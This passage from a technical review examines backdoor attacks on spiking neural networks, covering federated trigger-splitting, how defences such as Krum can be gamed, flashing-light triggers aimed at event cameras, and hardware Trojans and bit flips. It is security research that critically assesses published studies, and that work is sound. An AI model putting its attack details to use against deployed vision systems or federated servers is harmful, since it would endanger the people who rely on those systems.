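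In real federated learning, devices hold different kinds of data. One person's phone may record mostly waving and another's mostly clapping. Abad and colleagues imitated this by distributing the classes unevenly. With two attackers and 50 devices, all selected, the ASR fell from 32.29% to 22.92% on DVS128-Gesture but rose from 60.77% to 73.95% on CIFAR10-DVS, although they say that the uneven distribution drastically lowered the ASR of two attackers on the harder datasets. With eight attackers, the ASR fell on both datasets, from 84.38% to 25.7% on DVS128-Gesture and from 100% to 75.9% on CIFAR10-DVS.

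### Is it the split or the extra attackers?

Abad and colleagues call the malicious devices non-colluding and assume that no device can interact with another. But the attackers must all use the same target class and the same square, and they must know how many of them there are and who takes which frames. They could agree on this before training starts and never communicate again, or one person could control all the devices, but both arrangements are a form of agreement. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of attacks that spread a backdoor over several devices, lists Time Bandits as an attack without coordination, which seems to understate how much the attackers must agree on. The review describes the attack that inspired Time Bandits, in which each device trains on one patch of an image trigger, as relying on an offline agreement about who uses which patch. Time Bandits needs the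 same kind of agreement about frames.

A more serious problem with comparing one attacker to two is that adding the second doubles the amount of poisoned data and raises the chance that the server selects at least one attacker. Any gain could come from these changes rather than from splitting the trigger. A fair test would compare two attackers who each have the complete trigger with two who each have half. Abad and colleagues did not run this test. Lian and colleagues looked for such a comparison in 19 studies, including Time Bandits, and found none.

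They then ran it themselves on conventional networks, with image patches as triggers. Of 100 devices, either one had the full trigger, four had the full trigger, or four had one piece each. Using four attackers with the full trigger instead of one raised the ASR in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among four attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points compared with giving each the full trigger, when both versions were tuned equally. Splitting helped on several datasets when the pieces were in the four corners of the image, but mostly did not when they were close together.

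Lian and colleagues also tested each piece of the trigger separately. In networks trained on the pieces, the most effective single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's attack success rate, compared with 19% in networks trained on the full trigger. Split training had taught the networks several partly effective triggers.

The same may happen with slices of time, though the evidence from images isn't enough to confirm it. An SNN applies the same weights at every time step, so a square in the top-left corner passes through the same connections in frame 2 as in frame 12. A network that learned the square from the first eight frames could well respond to it in the last eight. If so, an attacker wouldn't need to control the whole recording at test time. Testing each half of the trigger on its own would check this, but Abad and colleagues report results only for the full trigger.

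The strongest evidence for Time Bandits comes from N-MNIST with unevenly distributed data. When Abad and colleagues made the distribution slightly uneven, with ten devices all selected, one scaled attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 8.94%, while two attackers with half the trigger each stayed at 100%. The gap remained at two higher levels of unevenness. Two attackers may simply have been more reliable because two devices hold a wider range of classes between them. The single attacker's collapse is also odd enough to make the clean accuracy of those networks worth checking.

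Abad and colleagues present concealment as another advantage, since each poisoned recording has the trigger in fewer frames. Their measurements are hard to follow. With two attackers, half of the frames in each poisoned recording are untouched, so the average squared difference from the clean recording should halve. On N-MNIST it fell to a quarter, from 8.57 to 2.14. Structural similarity should have risen from 87.7% to about 94% but reached only 88.8%. In any case, the server receives only weights, so nobody inspects the poisoned recordings except perhaps the owner of a compromised device. At test time, when someone might be watching, the trigger appears in every frame.

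### Spikewhisper

*Spikewhisper* (2024) appeared a month after Time Bandits and has the same central idea. It is modeled on time-division multiplexing, in which several senders share one channel by taking turns. Each malicious device places its own part of the trigger in one slice of the recording and can choose that part's polarity and movement. The experiments use three slices of six frames each.

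*Spikewhisper* describes its attackers as conspirators, which is more consistent than calling them non-colluding. It also assumes that they take part in every round. This removes the uncertainty that made the Time Bandits results erratic, but it is a strong assumption. If a server picks 5 of 50 devices at random, three particular devices are all in the same round about once in 2,000 rounds. The attackers would need either some influence over the server's choice or a system in which all devices always take part, such as a small group of hospitals or factories.

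The divided trigger had a higher ASR than an undivided one on both event datasets tested, and the result was sensitive to how long the trigger lasted. Both versions contain the same number of trigger pixels, so the comparison is better than the one in *Time Bandits*. But *Spikewhisper* doesn't state how many attackers used the undivided trigger. If three did, the result supports splitting the trigger, but if only one did, the divided version also had three times as many malicious updates, which alone might explain its success. Lian and colleagues found this pattern in earlier image studies, which matched the number of trigger pixels but not the number of attackers.

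### What the server can inspect

The server can't look at the devices' data or watch them train. In the simplest form of federated learning, it sees every update and who sent it, and it can keep a history of both. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) counted which defences a set of attack papers had tested, and Krum and FoolsGold were the most common. Both look for suspicious updates, but in almost opposite ways.

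Krum selects an update that lies close to the others. The server assumes that at most f of the n updates are malicious. For each update, it adds up the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and the update with the smallest total becomes the next global network. A heavily scaled update is far from all the others, so Krum rejects it. The Multi-Krum variant averages several of the updates with the smallest totals.

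Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that Krum can help a careful attacker. Suppose ten devices send updates, Krum is set to tolerate one attacker (f = 1), and the nine honest updates all have a length of 1 but point in unrelated directions. Any two honest updates are about 1.41 apart, but a very short update from the attacker is only about 1 away from each of them. The attacker's seven nearest distances add up to about 7, while each honest device's add up to 1 + 6 × 1.41, or about 9.5. Krum therefore picks the attacker's update, and because it doesn't average that update with the others, the attacker doesn't need to scale it up. Fitting a backdoor into such a short update is difficult, however, and may take several rounds.

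FoolsGold measures the angle between the devices' updates and reduces the influence of devices whose updates are too similar, on the assumption that attackers with a common goal push the weights in the same direction. This doesn't help against an attacker with a single device, because there is no second malicious update to compare. Dividing the trigger among several attackers might make their updates less similar, which could be a better reason to divide it than hiding it in the data. If the trigger is divided into time slices, the effect may be small, because the attackers share a target class and use the same corner of the frame, and the network applies the same weights to every slice.

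Clipping limits how long any update can be. If an update is longer than a bound S, the server shrinks it to length S:

clipped update = (L − G) · min(1, S/‖L − G‖)

In the ten-device example, if the attacker changes only weight A, the scaled update has a length of 4.0. With S = 0.4, clipping cuts it to 0.4, and the average moves to 0.54, as it would have without scaling. Clipping doesn't stop an attacker who controls more devices, since each one can contribute up to the bound. Servers often add random noise as well. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their attack on a word-prediction network still worked despite both measures when the attacker controlled 5% of the devices in a round. Bounds tight enough to stop it also made the network much worse at its normal task.

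Their adaptive attacker added a second term to its training loss that penalised whatever the server's detector would flag as unusual, so that training produced a backdoored network that also looked normal. Neither federated attack on SNNs does this.

Many federated systems hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal something about the data behind it. They use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, two devices agree on a random number, say 7. One adds it to an update of 0.40 and sends 7.40, and the other subtracts it from −0.02 and sends −7.02. Neither number alone reveals the update, but the sum is still 0.38. The server therefore can't compare the distances between updates for Krum or the angles for FoolsGold, and it can't measure an update's length to clip it. It also can't trace a backdoor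 to the device that sent it. Unless the aggregation method has built-in checks, the operator has to choose between protecting the devices' privacy from the server and letting the server look for attackers.

### Have these defences been tested on spiking networks?

The February 2024 version of *Time Bandits* describes the defences Krum and FoolsGold as unexplored for SNNs and leaves them to future work. Abad and colleagues tested only STRIP, which a device would run on live inputs after training. *Spikewhisper* tests no defence.

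The nearest evidence on divided triggers again comes from Lian and colleagues' image experiments. They tested four defences on CIFAR-10 with a conventional network. FLAME groups similar updates, discards outliers, clips the rest and adds noise. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small set of clean data. These are the ASRs with four attackers:

| Defence | Each attacker has the full trigger | Each attacker has one piece |
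|---|---|---|
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Splitting the trigger did not help the attackers get past any of the four defences. But Lian and colleagues' attackers did not scale their updates or adapt to the defence, so Multi-Krum's good result may not hold against an attacker who deliberately keeps the update small. The trigger pieces were also close together, which is the arrangement where splitting helps least.

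In *The Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks in Federated Learning with Compression*, Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a defence on federated SNNs, but against attackers who want to ruin the network's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. Twenty devices trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the defence compressed each update by keeping only its largest 10% of values. In the most damaging attack, MinMax, the attacker sends an update that deviates as much as possible while staying no further from the honest updates than they are from each other. Compression raised the SNN's accuracy under this attack from about 30% to about 70%, close to the 77% it reached without an attack. A conventional network improved only from around 40% to 47%.

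The contrast suggests that updates in spiking and conventional networks differ enough for a defence to work much better on one than on the other. Results for Krum or FoolsGold on conventional networks may therefore not predict how well they work on SNNs. The compression probably wouldn't stop a backdoor. It works against MinMax because the attack disturbs the largest values less than the others, but a backdoor attacker can choose which 10% of the weights to change and make those changes as large as necessary. Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Walter and colleagues on backdoors in federated SNNs and a defence against them.

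A server can also examine the combined network instead of the separate updates, even with secure aggregation. Li and colleagues' detection method needs no data, so it would suit a server that holds no recordings. How well it would detect a backdoor weakened by averaging is an open question. A positive result also wouldn't identify the device that planted the backdoor, so that device could plant it again in the next round.

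## How can an attacker trigger the backdoor through a real event camera?

An attacker can activate a planted backdoor by adding a trigger to the events after the camera has recorded them, or by changing the scene so that the camera records the trigger. Most experiments on SNN backdoors add the trigger by altering the test files, which assumes that the attacker can edit recorded events, though few state this assumption. *Flashy Backdoor*, from 2024, appears to be the only study that has tested an SNN backdoor with a trigger in front of a real event camera.

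| | Editing the event stream | Changing the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker acts | Between the sensor and the network | In front of the lens |
| What the attacker needs | Malicious software or hardware in the victim's system | A line of sight to the camera |
| Possible triggers | Any pattern of events, including patterns that no real scene could cause | Only changes in brightness that the pixels register |
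| Who might notice | Someone who monitors the device | People nearby |

### Editing the stream

Abad and colleagues add squares to finished frames, Miah and colleagues reorder the frames, and Baek and colleagues scatter sparse events across them. In *Event Trojan*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) insert simulated events into the raw stream before software turns it into frames. To use any of these attacks with a live camera, an attacker would need access to the victim's system.

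Research on editing event streams began before research on SNN backdoors. Marchisio, Pira and colleagues (2021), in *DVS-Attacks*, placed an attacker between an event camera and an SNN that had no backdoor. The attacker could change the events, and any wrong answer counted as a success. These are the network's accuracies under four of their attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | DVS128-Gesture | N-MNIST |
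|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% | 95% |
| Sparse | Values in selected frames, chosen with gradients | 15.2% | 4% |
| Frame | Every pixel on the border, throughout the recording | 9.9% | 8% |
| Corner | A growing group of pixels in one corner | 0% | 0% |
| Dash | Two neighbouring pixels, usually near the edge | 0% | 0% |

The 0% results are partly due to the method. The Corner and Dash attacks feed each altered recording to the network and keep trying new pixels until the network misclassifies it. An attacker can do this with a stored recording, but not with a live gesture.

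These attacks also produce events that a camera would rarely record. The chosen pixels record both a rise and a fall in brightness at every time step. A mask filter easily removes these pixels because it counts each pixel's events and deletes any pixel whose count exceeds a limit T.

Marchisio and colleagues then designed a fifth attack for an attacker who knows about the filter. It moves to a new pair of pixels after a set number of steps, so no pixel exceeds the limit. When T was at least that number, accuracy on DVS128-Gesture stayed below 23.5%. When the attack moved every 50 steps and T was 25, accuracy recovered to 71.2%. But a filter this strict also lowers accuracy on clean recordings by more than 20%, so the remaining loss probably comes mostly from the filter.

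Editing the event stream is still the usual approach. *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (2021) describes shifting events in time and adding new ones. *Spatio-Temporal Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event Streams* (Ren, Yang and Wu, 2026) reports 100% success with altered event streams. In *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (2026), Dipu, Miah and colleagues changed the times of up to 10% of the events in DVS128-Gesture recordings. A convolutional SNN then misclassified 81.6% of the recordings it had previously classified correctly. Every event stayed within its original time window, so a monitor that only counts the events at each pixel in each window would detect no change.

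*DVS-Attacks* and these three later papers all attack networks that have no backdoor, so an attacker who can edit the stream may not need one. But Dipu and colleagues calculate gradients through the victim's network for each recording, and Marchisio and colleagues query it repeatedly. A fixed backdoor trigger requires neither gradients nor queries, and it makes the network predict a class that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor would therefore suit an attacker who can run a small piece of code on the victim's device but has no copy of the network.

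### Why a constant pattern disappears

A static digital trigger, such as a square that appears in all 16 frames, doesn't work in front of a fixed camera. Each pixel in an event camera stores a reference brightness and compares the current brightness with it. The pixel sends an event when:

|ln I − ln I_ref| ≥ θ

I is the current brightness, I_ref is the reference brightness, and θ is the contrast threshold. The pixel updates its reference after each event, so a constant light soon stops producing events.

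*Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) simulates an event camera with a threshold of θ = 0.2. A lamp that doubles the brightness at a pixel raises ln I by 0.69, so at this threshold the pixel sends three ON events in quick succession, then nothing while the lamp stays on. When the lamp goes off, the pixel sends three OFF events.

A lamp projecting a steady square would therefore appear in one frame and leave the other 15 without a trigger. To cause even one ON event per frame, the lamp would have to make the square 22% brighter each time, reaching about 24 times the starting brightness after 16 frames. In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño and colleagues reject this approach because the light would also affect the area around the square.

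They describe the pixel as adapting its threshold, but in the equation the reference changes and the threshold stays the same. The attacker therefore has to turn the light off before it can cause ON events again, and turning it off causes OFF events, so a repeated flash normally produces both polarities.

A constant pattern disappears only if both the camera and the pattern are still. If either moves, the edges of a printed square sweep across the pixels and cause events. The camera then records moving outlines, which look quite different from the filled squares in the digital experiments.

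### The attacker in Flashy Backdoor

In *Flashy Backdoor*, the victim either uses a public dataset that the attacker has altered or pays a training service that alters the data. The attacker adds mislabelled recordings containing a digital trigger but has no other control over training. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or weights and can't access the victim's held-out validation set. At test time, they can access the victim's camera and imitate the digital trigger with a light.

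Riaño and colleagues use one poisoned recording for every ten clean ones, although they describe the amount of poisoned data as small. For DVS128-Gesture, that is more than 100 poisoned recordings. The experiments also use only one architecture per dataset, so the results don't show how well an attacker could choose a trigger for an unfamiliar network.

They developed the attack in three steps:

- The framed trigger is a square in the top-left corner that appears in only a few consecutive frames.
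- The strobing trigger is the same square with clean frames between its appearances, so that a light could go off and on again.
- The flashy trigger fills the whole frame and also leaves at least one clean frame between flashes. An attacker can imitate it by pointing a flashing light at the camera, without having to place a square precisely.

### Size, duration and timing

Larger triggers need fewer frames. Riaño and colleagues measured these ASRs on DVS128-Gesture, averaging each over three runs. The framed triggers had events of one polarity and started in the first frame.

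| Size of the trigger | Frames with the trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 12.4% |
| 10% | 6 | 63.4% |
| 10% | 7 | 15.5% |
| 10% | 8 | 58.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 60.5% |
| 20% | 6 | 75.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 41.0% |
| 30% | 4 | 88.8% |
| 30% | 7 | 100% |
| 100% | 1 | 19.3% |
| 100% | 2 | 98.8% |
| 100% | 3 | 100% |

Results for small triggers varied widely between runs. For example, the 41.0% average has a standard deviation of 51.7 percentage points, which fits one run that succeeded almost completely and two that failed. This variation also explains why the 10% trigger did better with six frames than with seven. An attacker with only one chance to poison the data can't rely on such a trigger.

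Riaño and colleagues conclude that a large trigger in a few frames works better than a smaller one in more frames. They compare a 30% trigger in four frames with a 20% trigger in six. The gap is 13 points, but the standard deviation of the weaker result is 36, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The full-frame results support the conclusion much better.

Timing matters too. These are the ASRs for a full-frame trigger:

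| Position in the recording | Frames with the trigger | Without gaps | One clean frame between flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 19.3% | – |
| Start | 2 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Middle | 1 | 47.3% | – |
| Middle | 2 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| End | 1 | 11.1% | – |
| End | 4 | – | 50.9% |
| End | 5 | – | 100% |
| End | 6 | 24.7% | – |
| End | 8 | 86.0% | – |

Riaño and colleagues suggest that a late trigger leaves the neurons less time to build up potential and fire, but they note that this needs further testing. Their suggestion doesn't explain why a single frame worked better in the middle than at the start.

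Gaps between flashes seem to help when the trigger is at the end of the recording, but some of the benefit may come from the trigger starting earlier. Five flashes with a clean frame between each pair take up nine frames, so if the last flash is in frame 16, the first is in frame 8. A trigger of six consecutive frames ending in the same frame would start in frame 11. A fair comparison would give both triggers the same first frame.

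The effect of the gap is also inconsistent between tests. For a 20% trigger in three frames at the start, with gaps of one frame, one table in the paper lists an ASR of 12.2% and another lists 99.0%. The second table omits the polarity, and a different polarity might account for the difference.

Riaño and colleagues report no loss of clean accuracy from these triggers. However, the CIFAR10-DVS networks they trained for their defence tests reached a clean accuracy of 67.5% with a static square and 63.4% with a full-frame trigger in six frames. A flash that fills the frame may therefore slightly reduce clean accuracy on harder datasets.

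### The test with a real light

For the physical test, Riaño and colleagues trained networks on DVS128-Gesture with digital full-frame triggers. They recorded four people making the same gestures in front of another event camera, a Metavision EVK3-HD. They adjusted its sensitivity to match the original dataset, cut the recordings to about six seconds and reduced them to 128 × 128 pixels. There were 89 clean recordings and 78 in which they flashed a household flashlight or a red laser pointer at the camera. They did not train any network on these recordings.

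The control was a network without a backdoor. It classified 76.4% of the clean recordings correctly, compared with about 90% in digital tests on DVS128-Gesture, so the new camera and people made the task harder even without an attack. On the flashed recordings, its accuracy was 61.5%, and it assigned seven of the 78 (9.0%) to the target class.

Each cell below gives a backdoored network's accuracy on the clean recordings, then its ASR on the flashed ones. The columns show how many flashes the digital trigger contained during training.

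| Polarity of the digital trigger | One flash | Three flashes | Five flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 (one polarity) | 73.0% / 38.5% | 72.7% / 45.7% | 70.0% / 43.6% |
| p2 (the other polarity) | 53.2% / 65.4% | 60.3% / 60.7% | 50.2% / 66.2% |
| p3 (both polarities) | 67.8% / 32.0% | 71.5% / 97.9% | 70.0% / 90.2% |

The best setting reached an average ASR of 97.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. These figures are consistent with two runs at 100% and one at 93.6%. The clean network chose the target class for only 9.0% of the same recordings, so the backdoor must account for nearly all of this success. This is strong evidence that a network can learn a trigger from edited files and then respond to a real light.

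Triggers with both polarities worked best because most real flashes contained both. Each frame covers about 0.375 seconds, so a quick flash switches on and off within one frame. An attacker could learn this beforehand by testing a light on any event camera. The number of flashes is harder to choose, since the ASR for p3 was 32.0% with one flash in training but 97.9% with three.

The paper gives one combined ASR for the flashlight and the laser and doesn't state how many recordings used each. Readers therefore can't tell whether one light worked much better than the other, except in the best setting, where almost every recording succeeded.

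### When other lights flash

Riaño and colleagues did not test whether flashes from other sources, such as a room light or a bicycle lamp, also trigger the backdoor. Their control shows only that a flash rarely makes a network without the backdoor predict the target class.

Flashing lights can overwhelm an event camera. In *Improving Fast Auto-Focus with Event Polarity* (2023), a lamp flashing 20 times a second caused so many events that a focusing method based on the event rate failed. A lamp at that speed flashes seven or eight times within one 0.375-second frame. If it were bright enough, it could fill every frame with events of both polarities, much like a p3 trigger without gaps.

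Accidental activation would make the backdoor easier to discover, because the network would keep giving the same wrong answer under the same lights. The victim might still blame the lights, since flashes seem to lower a clean network's accuracy too. An attacker could try to prevent accidental activation by adding correctly labeled recordings with other flash patterns to the training data, but this would require altering more data.

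Timing the flashes is also harder with a live camera. The networks learned to respond to flashes at the start of a recording, and the researchers chose where each test recording began. Three flashes with gaps cover five frames, or about 1.9 seconds. If the victim's software cuts the stream into separate six-second windows, the attacker doesn't know when the next window starts, and flashes near the end of one might fail. Flashing continuously would remove the need to guess, but the network might not recognise a longer trigger.

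### Distance, aim and ambient light

The flashlight was only 20 cm from the sensor, at 45° from the centre of the lens. At greater distances its beam spread too much to produce the trigger reliably. Someone who can stand that close to a camera could also cover the lens, although this wouldn't let them choose which class the network predicts.

Riaño and colleagues report that the laser produced the same trigger from different positions and distances, but don't give the distances. They suggest a stronger or narrower beam for attacks from further away. A narrow beam is harder to aim, especially at the lens of a moving camera. At ten metres, an error of one degree moves the spot by 17 cm.

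*Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023), a study of conventional cameras, notes that aiming light directly at the camera takes much less power than lighting the scene. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), which uses pulsed light against another kind of conventional camera, reports that the feasibility of such an attack depends on conditions such as the strength and height of the source, its distance and angle, the ambient light and the timing of the pulses. *Flashy Backdoor* doesn't measure how the ASR changes with any of these conditions.

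Ambient light matters because the pixels respond to relative changes. If the background light at a pixel is A and the flash adds F, the pixel sends an ON event only if:

ln((A + F)/A) ≥ θ

With θ = 0.2, the flash must add light equal to at least 22% of the background. If daylight made the background 100 times as bright as in the test room, the flash would have to be 100 times as strong. Moving a flashlight from 20 cm to two metres away makes the flash about 100 times weaker, because its light spreads over roughly 100 times the area. A flashlight that works indoors at arm's length could therefore easily fail outdoors. Riaño and colleagues leave changes in lighting, background activity and weather to future work.

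A moving camera might also make the flash stand out less, because it records events from edges all over the scene and the frames between flashes would no longer be nearly empty. The physical test matched the conditions of DVS128-Gesture, where people stand in front of a still background, so it doesn't support conclusions about cars or drones.

People nearby would probably notice a flashlight pointed at a camera from 20 cm. This matters less if the attacker is alone with the camera, for example as the person making the gesture. An attacker may also be able to use less noticeable light. *Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* (2025) reports high success rates for light pulses that it describes as undetectable, but the networks it tested had no backdoor. It is an open question whether such pulses could trigger one.

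### Patterns on clothing

A physical attack on an event camera can use clothing instead of a light. Lin and colleagues designed a black-and-white clothing pattern that hides the wearer from a pedestrian detector. The detector is a conventional network without a backdoor, and the attacker has white-box access to it. The researchers animated a 3D model of a person, simulated the events a camera would record, and used the detector's gradients to adjust the pattern. They then printed the pattern on paper, assembled it into clothes, and used a fixed event camera to record people wearing them.

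The table shows the share of event sequences in which the detector missed the person. The detector reports a person only if its confidence exceeds a threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Ordinary clothes, indoors (two sets) | Adversarial clothes, indoors | Adversarial clothes, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% and 0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0% and 0% | 37.9% | 21.6% |
| 0.25 | 4.3% and 0% | 74.3% | 46.0% |

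The indoor result shows that a pattern designed in simulation can still work when it is printed and recorded by a real event camera. However, the attack depends heavily on the threshold, which the user can lower if they accept more false detections. The outdoor figures are harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues give no results for ordinary clothes outdoors. They attribute the lower success outdoors to changing light and busier backgrounds.

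The printed pattern doesn't change, but the wearer's movement makes it visible to the camera. In simulated tests, a pattern on the legs alone hid the person in 21.9% of sequences, compared with 4.7% for the upper body alone. The pattern probably works better on the legs because they move more when a person walks.

An attacker could use the same kind of simulation to add patterned clothing to poisoned recordings, then wear that clothing to trigger the backdoor. The attacker would not need to aim a light or stand close to the camera, and bystanders would see only an unusual outfit. But the trigger would disappear whenever the wearer stood still, and nobody appears to have tested it on an SNN.

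## What can an attacker do through the chip that runs the network?

An attacker who controls the hardware can compromise the network without changing its training data or procedure. They can hide a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, in the chip during design or manufacture, or cause faults in a chip that is already in use. A hardware Trojan has a trigger circuit, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage when that condition occurs. Any of the design companies, factories and design software suppliers involved in producing a chip could add a Trojan.

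### How a small fault changes what a neuron does

A spiking neuron either fires or stays silent, so a small change to its threshold or weights can add or remove whole spikes. Lowering the threshold of the example neuron from the first section by 18% makes it fire twice on the same inputs, at steps 2 and 5, instead of once. If the chip stores the weight of 0.5 as the 8-bit number 64, flipping the top bit turns it into −64, and the neuron never fires.

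Spikes are also easy to fake. Many digital spiking chips represent a spike by the address of the neuron that fired. If a malicious circuit sends that address, the rest of the chip processes it like a real spike.

On an analogue chip, the threshold is a voltage that may depend on the power supply. *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (Nagarajan, Li and colleagues, 2022) simulated two common neuron circuits with a 1-volt supply. Lowering the supply to 0.8 volts lowered the threshold by about 18%. An attacker with access to the power port could do this without knowing anything about the network. Attacking a single layer would require a laser and knowledge of the chip's layout.

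In one simulated digit classifier, lowering every threshold by 20% reduced accuracy by 85.65%. The clean network's accuracy was only 75.92%, so this must be a relative fall, to about 11%, close to chance. However, the thresholds seem to have been changed while the network was learning, so an already trained network might react differently.

This attack uses no input trigger and affects every input while the voltage is wrong. It could still help a backdoor attacker, because *BadSNN*, by Miah and colleagues, requires a slightly raised threshold, and a higher supply voltage could raise it without changing the settings.

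In simulation, a circuit that keeps the threshold steady when the supply voltage changes prevented almost all of the accuracy loss. It added 65% to the area of a 200-neuron design, though the percentage could be smaller in a larger network because more neurons would share the circuit. Nagarajan and colleagues also propose adding a dummy neuron with a constant input, so that a change in its spike count indicates a fault. This adds only about 1% to area and power, but it detects only local voltage changes.

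### Flipping weights with a hidden circuit

*NeuroAttack* (Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues, 2020) describes a Trojan that changes weights when the input contains a trigger. The attacker works in the supply chain and knows the architecture and all the weights, but not the training data.

The attacker adds a switch for each bit they want to flip. The switch normally passes on the stored bit, but it passes on the opposite bit when the Trojan is active. A counter adds up the spikes of one target neuron and activates the switches when the total exceeds a limit. The counter returns to zero after each input, so the network processes the next clean input with the correct weights.

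Random bit flips do little damage unless there are many of them, so the attacker has to choose which bits to flip. Venceslai and colleagues calculate how strongly the network's error depends on each weight, pick the most sensitive weight, flip the bit that lowers accuracy most, and repeat. They adapted this search from *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), which targets conventional networks. Thirty flips were enough to ruin two networks trained on MNIST, and four reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 79% to about 10%. The search requires some labelled samples, so an attacker without the training data would need similar data from elsewhere.

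The attacker then uses gradients to design a patch or faint noise that makes the target neuron unusually active. The table shows how many of 10,000 test images activated the Trojan.

| Network | Layer of the target neuron | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | First | 0 | 10,000 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Second | 5 | 7,585 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | First | 15 | 9,904 |
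| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | First | 4 | 10,000 |

These figures appear to come from conventional networks. Venceslai and colleagues argue that the figures carry over to converted SNNs because a spiking neuron's firing rate follows the output of the original unit. They measured the trigger's reliability and the damage from the bit flips separately. The attack causes general failure on triggered inputs, and they give no ASR for a chosen class.

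They estimated the size of the Trojan but did not build it. Each flipped bit takes 18 transistors, which makes 72 for the CIFAR-10 network and 540 for the MNIST networks. The SNN version also needs a comparator and a counter. Their simulations last 50 time steps, so a six-bit counter would be enough. If N in their formula is the number of bits, this counter takes 120 transistors, more than the 72 used to flip bits in the CIFAR-10 network.

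### A neuron that never stops firing

*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker sells the chip and also trains the client's network in the cloud. This attacker has the client's data and the trained network, and controls the software that assigns the network's neurons to places on the chip.

The Trojan sits beside one hardware neuron and watches for a specific sequence of spikes, such as 1010101010. When the sequence appears, the circuit makes that neuron fire at every time step from then on. The attack takes four steps:

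1. The attacker simulates a fault in each neuron to find one that does serious damage when it fires constantly.
2. They choose a spike sequence that this neuron never produces on the client's data.
3. They use gradients to design an input that makes the neuron produce it.
4. They alter the chip's software so that it places this neuron where the Trojan is.

The researchers simulated the damage on N-MNIST, DVS128-Gesture and SHD, a dataset of spoken digits. They also built the Trojan into an SNN that recognises card suits on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The simulation results below are for the most damaging neuron in a hidden layer.

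| Task | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Simulation | 98.2% | 8.9% | 10% |
| DVS128-Gesture | Simulation | 86.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| SHD | Simulation | 76.6% | 5.2% | 5% |
| Card suits | FPGA | 85% | 25% | 25% |

On the FPGA, the network classified every card as "hearts". The attacker did not choose this class, but could probably search for a neuron that favours the class they want. Making an output neuron fire constantly would be an easy way to do this, since each output neuron stands for a class. Raptis and colleagues avoid output neurons because the output layer is small enough for a defender to inspect.

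Before activation, the Trojan increased the FPGA's use of logic blocks by 0.138% and its power use by 0.028%, or one milliwatt.

The trigger for the gesture network lasts only 15 milliseconds, but it specifies individual spikes at individual pixels. No ordinary scene would produce it, so the attacker needs a way to write to the input. Unlike the digital triggers in earlier sections, this one has to be sent only once, because a latch in the circuit then keeps the attack active for all later inputs. A latch normally loses its contents without power, so restarting the chip might stop the attack until someone sends the trigger again. Raptis and colleagues don't discuss this.

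Accidental activation could also expose the Trojan, because a single activation would disable the network. The chosen sequence never appeared in the 1,341 available gesture recordings, but these last only about 32 minutes in total. That is too short to rule out, at 95% confidence, an accidental activation about every 11 minutes on average.

An FPGA test is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show that someone could secretly insert the circuit into a manufactured chip. In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that evidence for Trojans and deliberate faults on manufactured neuromorphic chips is still limited.

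### Changing the memory after deployment

An attacker may be able to flip stored bits without adding a circuit. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a computer's main memory (DRAM) so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues use this to plant a backdoor in a conventional network by flipping one bit of a weight while the network is in use. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports 22,918 memory cells that Rowhammer could flip on two real machines. The attacker has to move the right weight onto such a cell, which requires running code on the victim's machine.

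These results may not carry over to neuromorphic chips, which often store weights beside the neurons instead of in DRAM. *RADAR* (2021), a defence for conventional networks, assumes that Rowhammer cannot reach on-chip memory. Some experimental neuromorphic chips use resistive memory, which may be vulnerable to a different attack. In NeuroHammer, described by Sorrentino and colleagues, repeated access to one cell heats its neighbours. It flipped 70% of targeted cells in fewer than 10,000 cycles, but only in simulation.

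Keeping the weights secret may not stop a hardware attacker. Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2025), in *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons Within Spiking Neural Networks*, recovered an SNN's weights and thresholds by measuring the hardware's power use. An attacker who only wants the network to fail generally may not need the weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports success in up to 98.7% of runs on conventional networks, using simulated memory.

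### Do these attacks count as backdoors?

Venceslai and colleagues call their Trojan a hardware backdoor, whereas Raptis and colleagues distinguish theirs from backdoors, which they define by poisoned training data. A backdoor could instead be defined as any planted behaviour, wherever it is located, that turns a trigger into an output the attacker chose. Neither SNN Trojan fully meets that definition, because neither lets the attacker choose the class.

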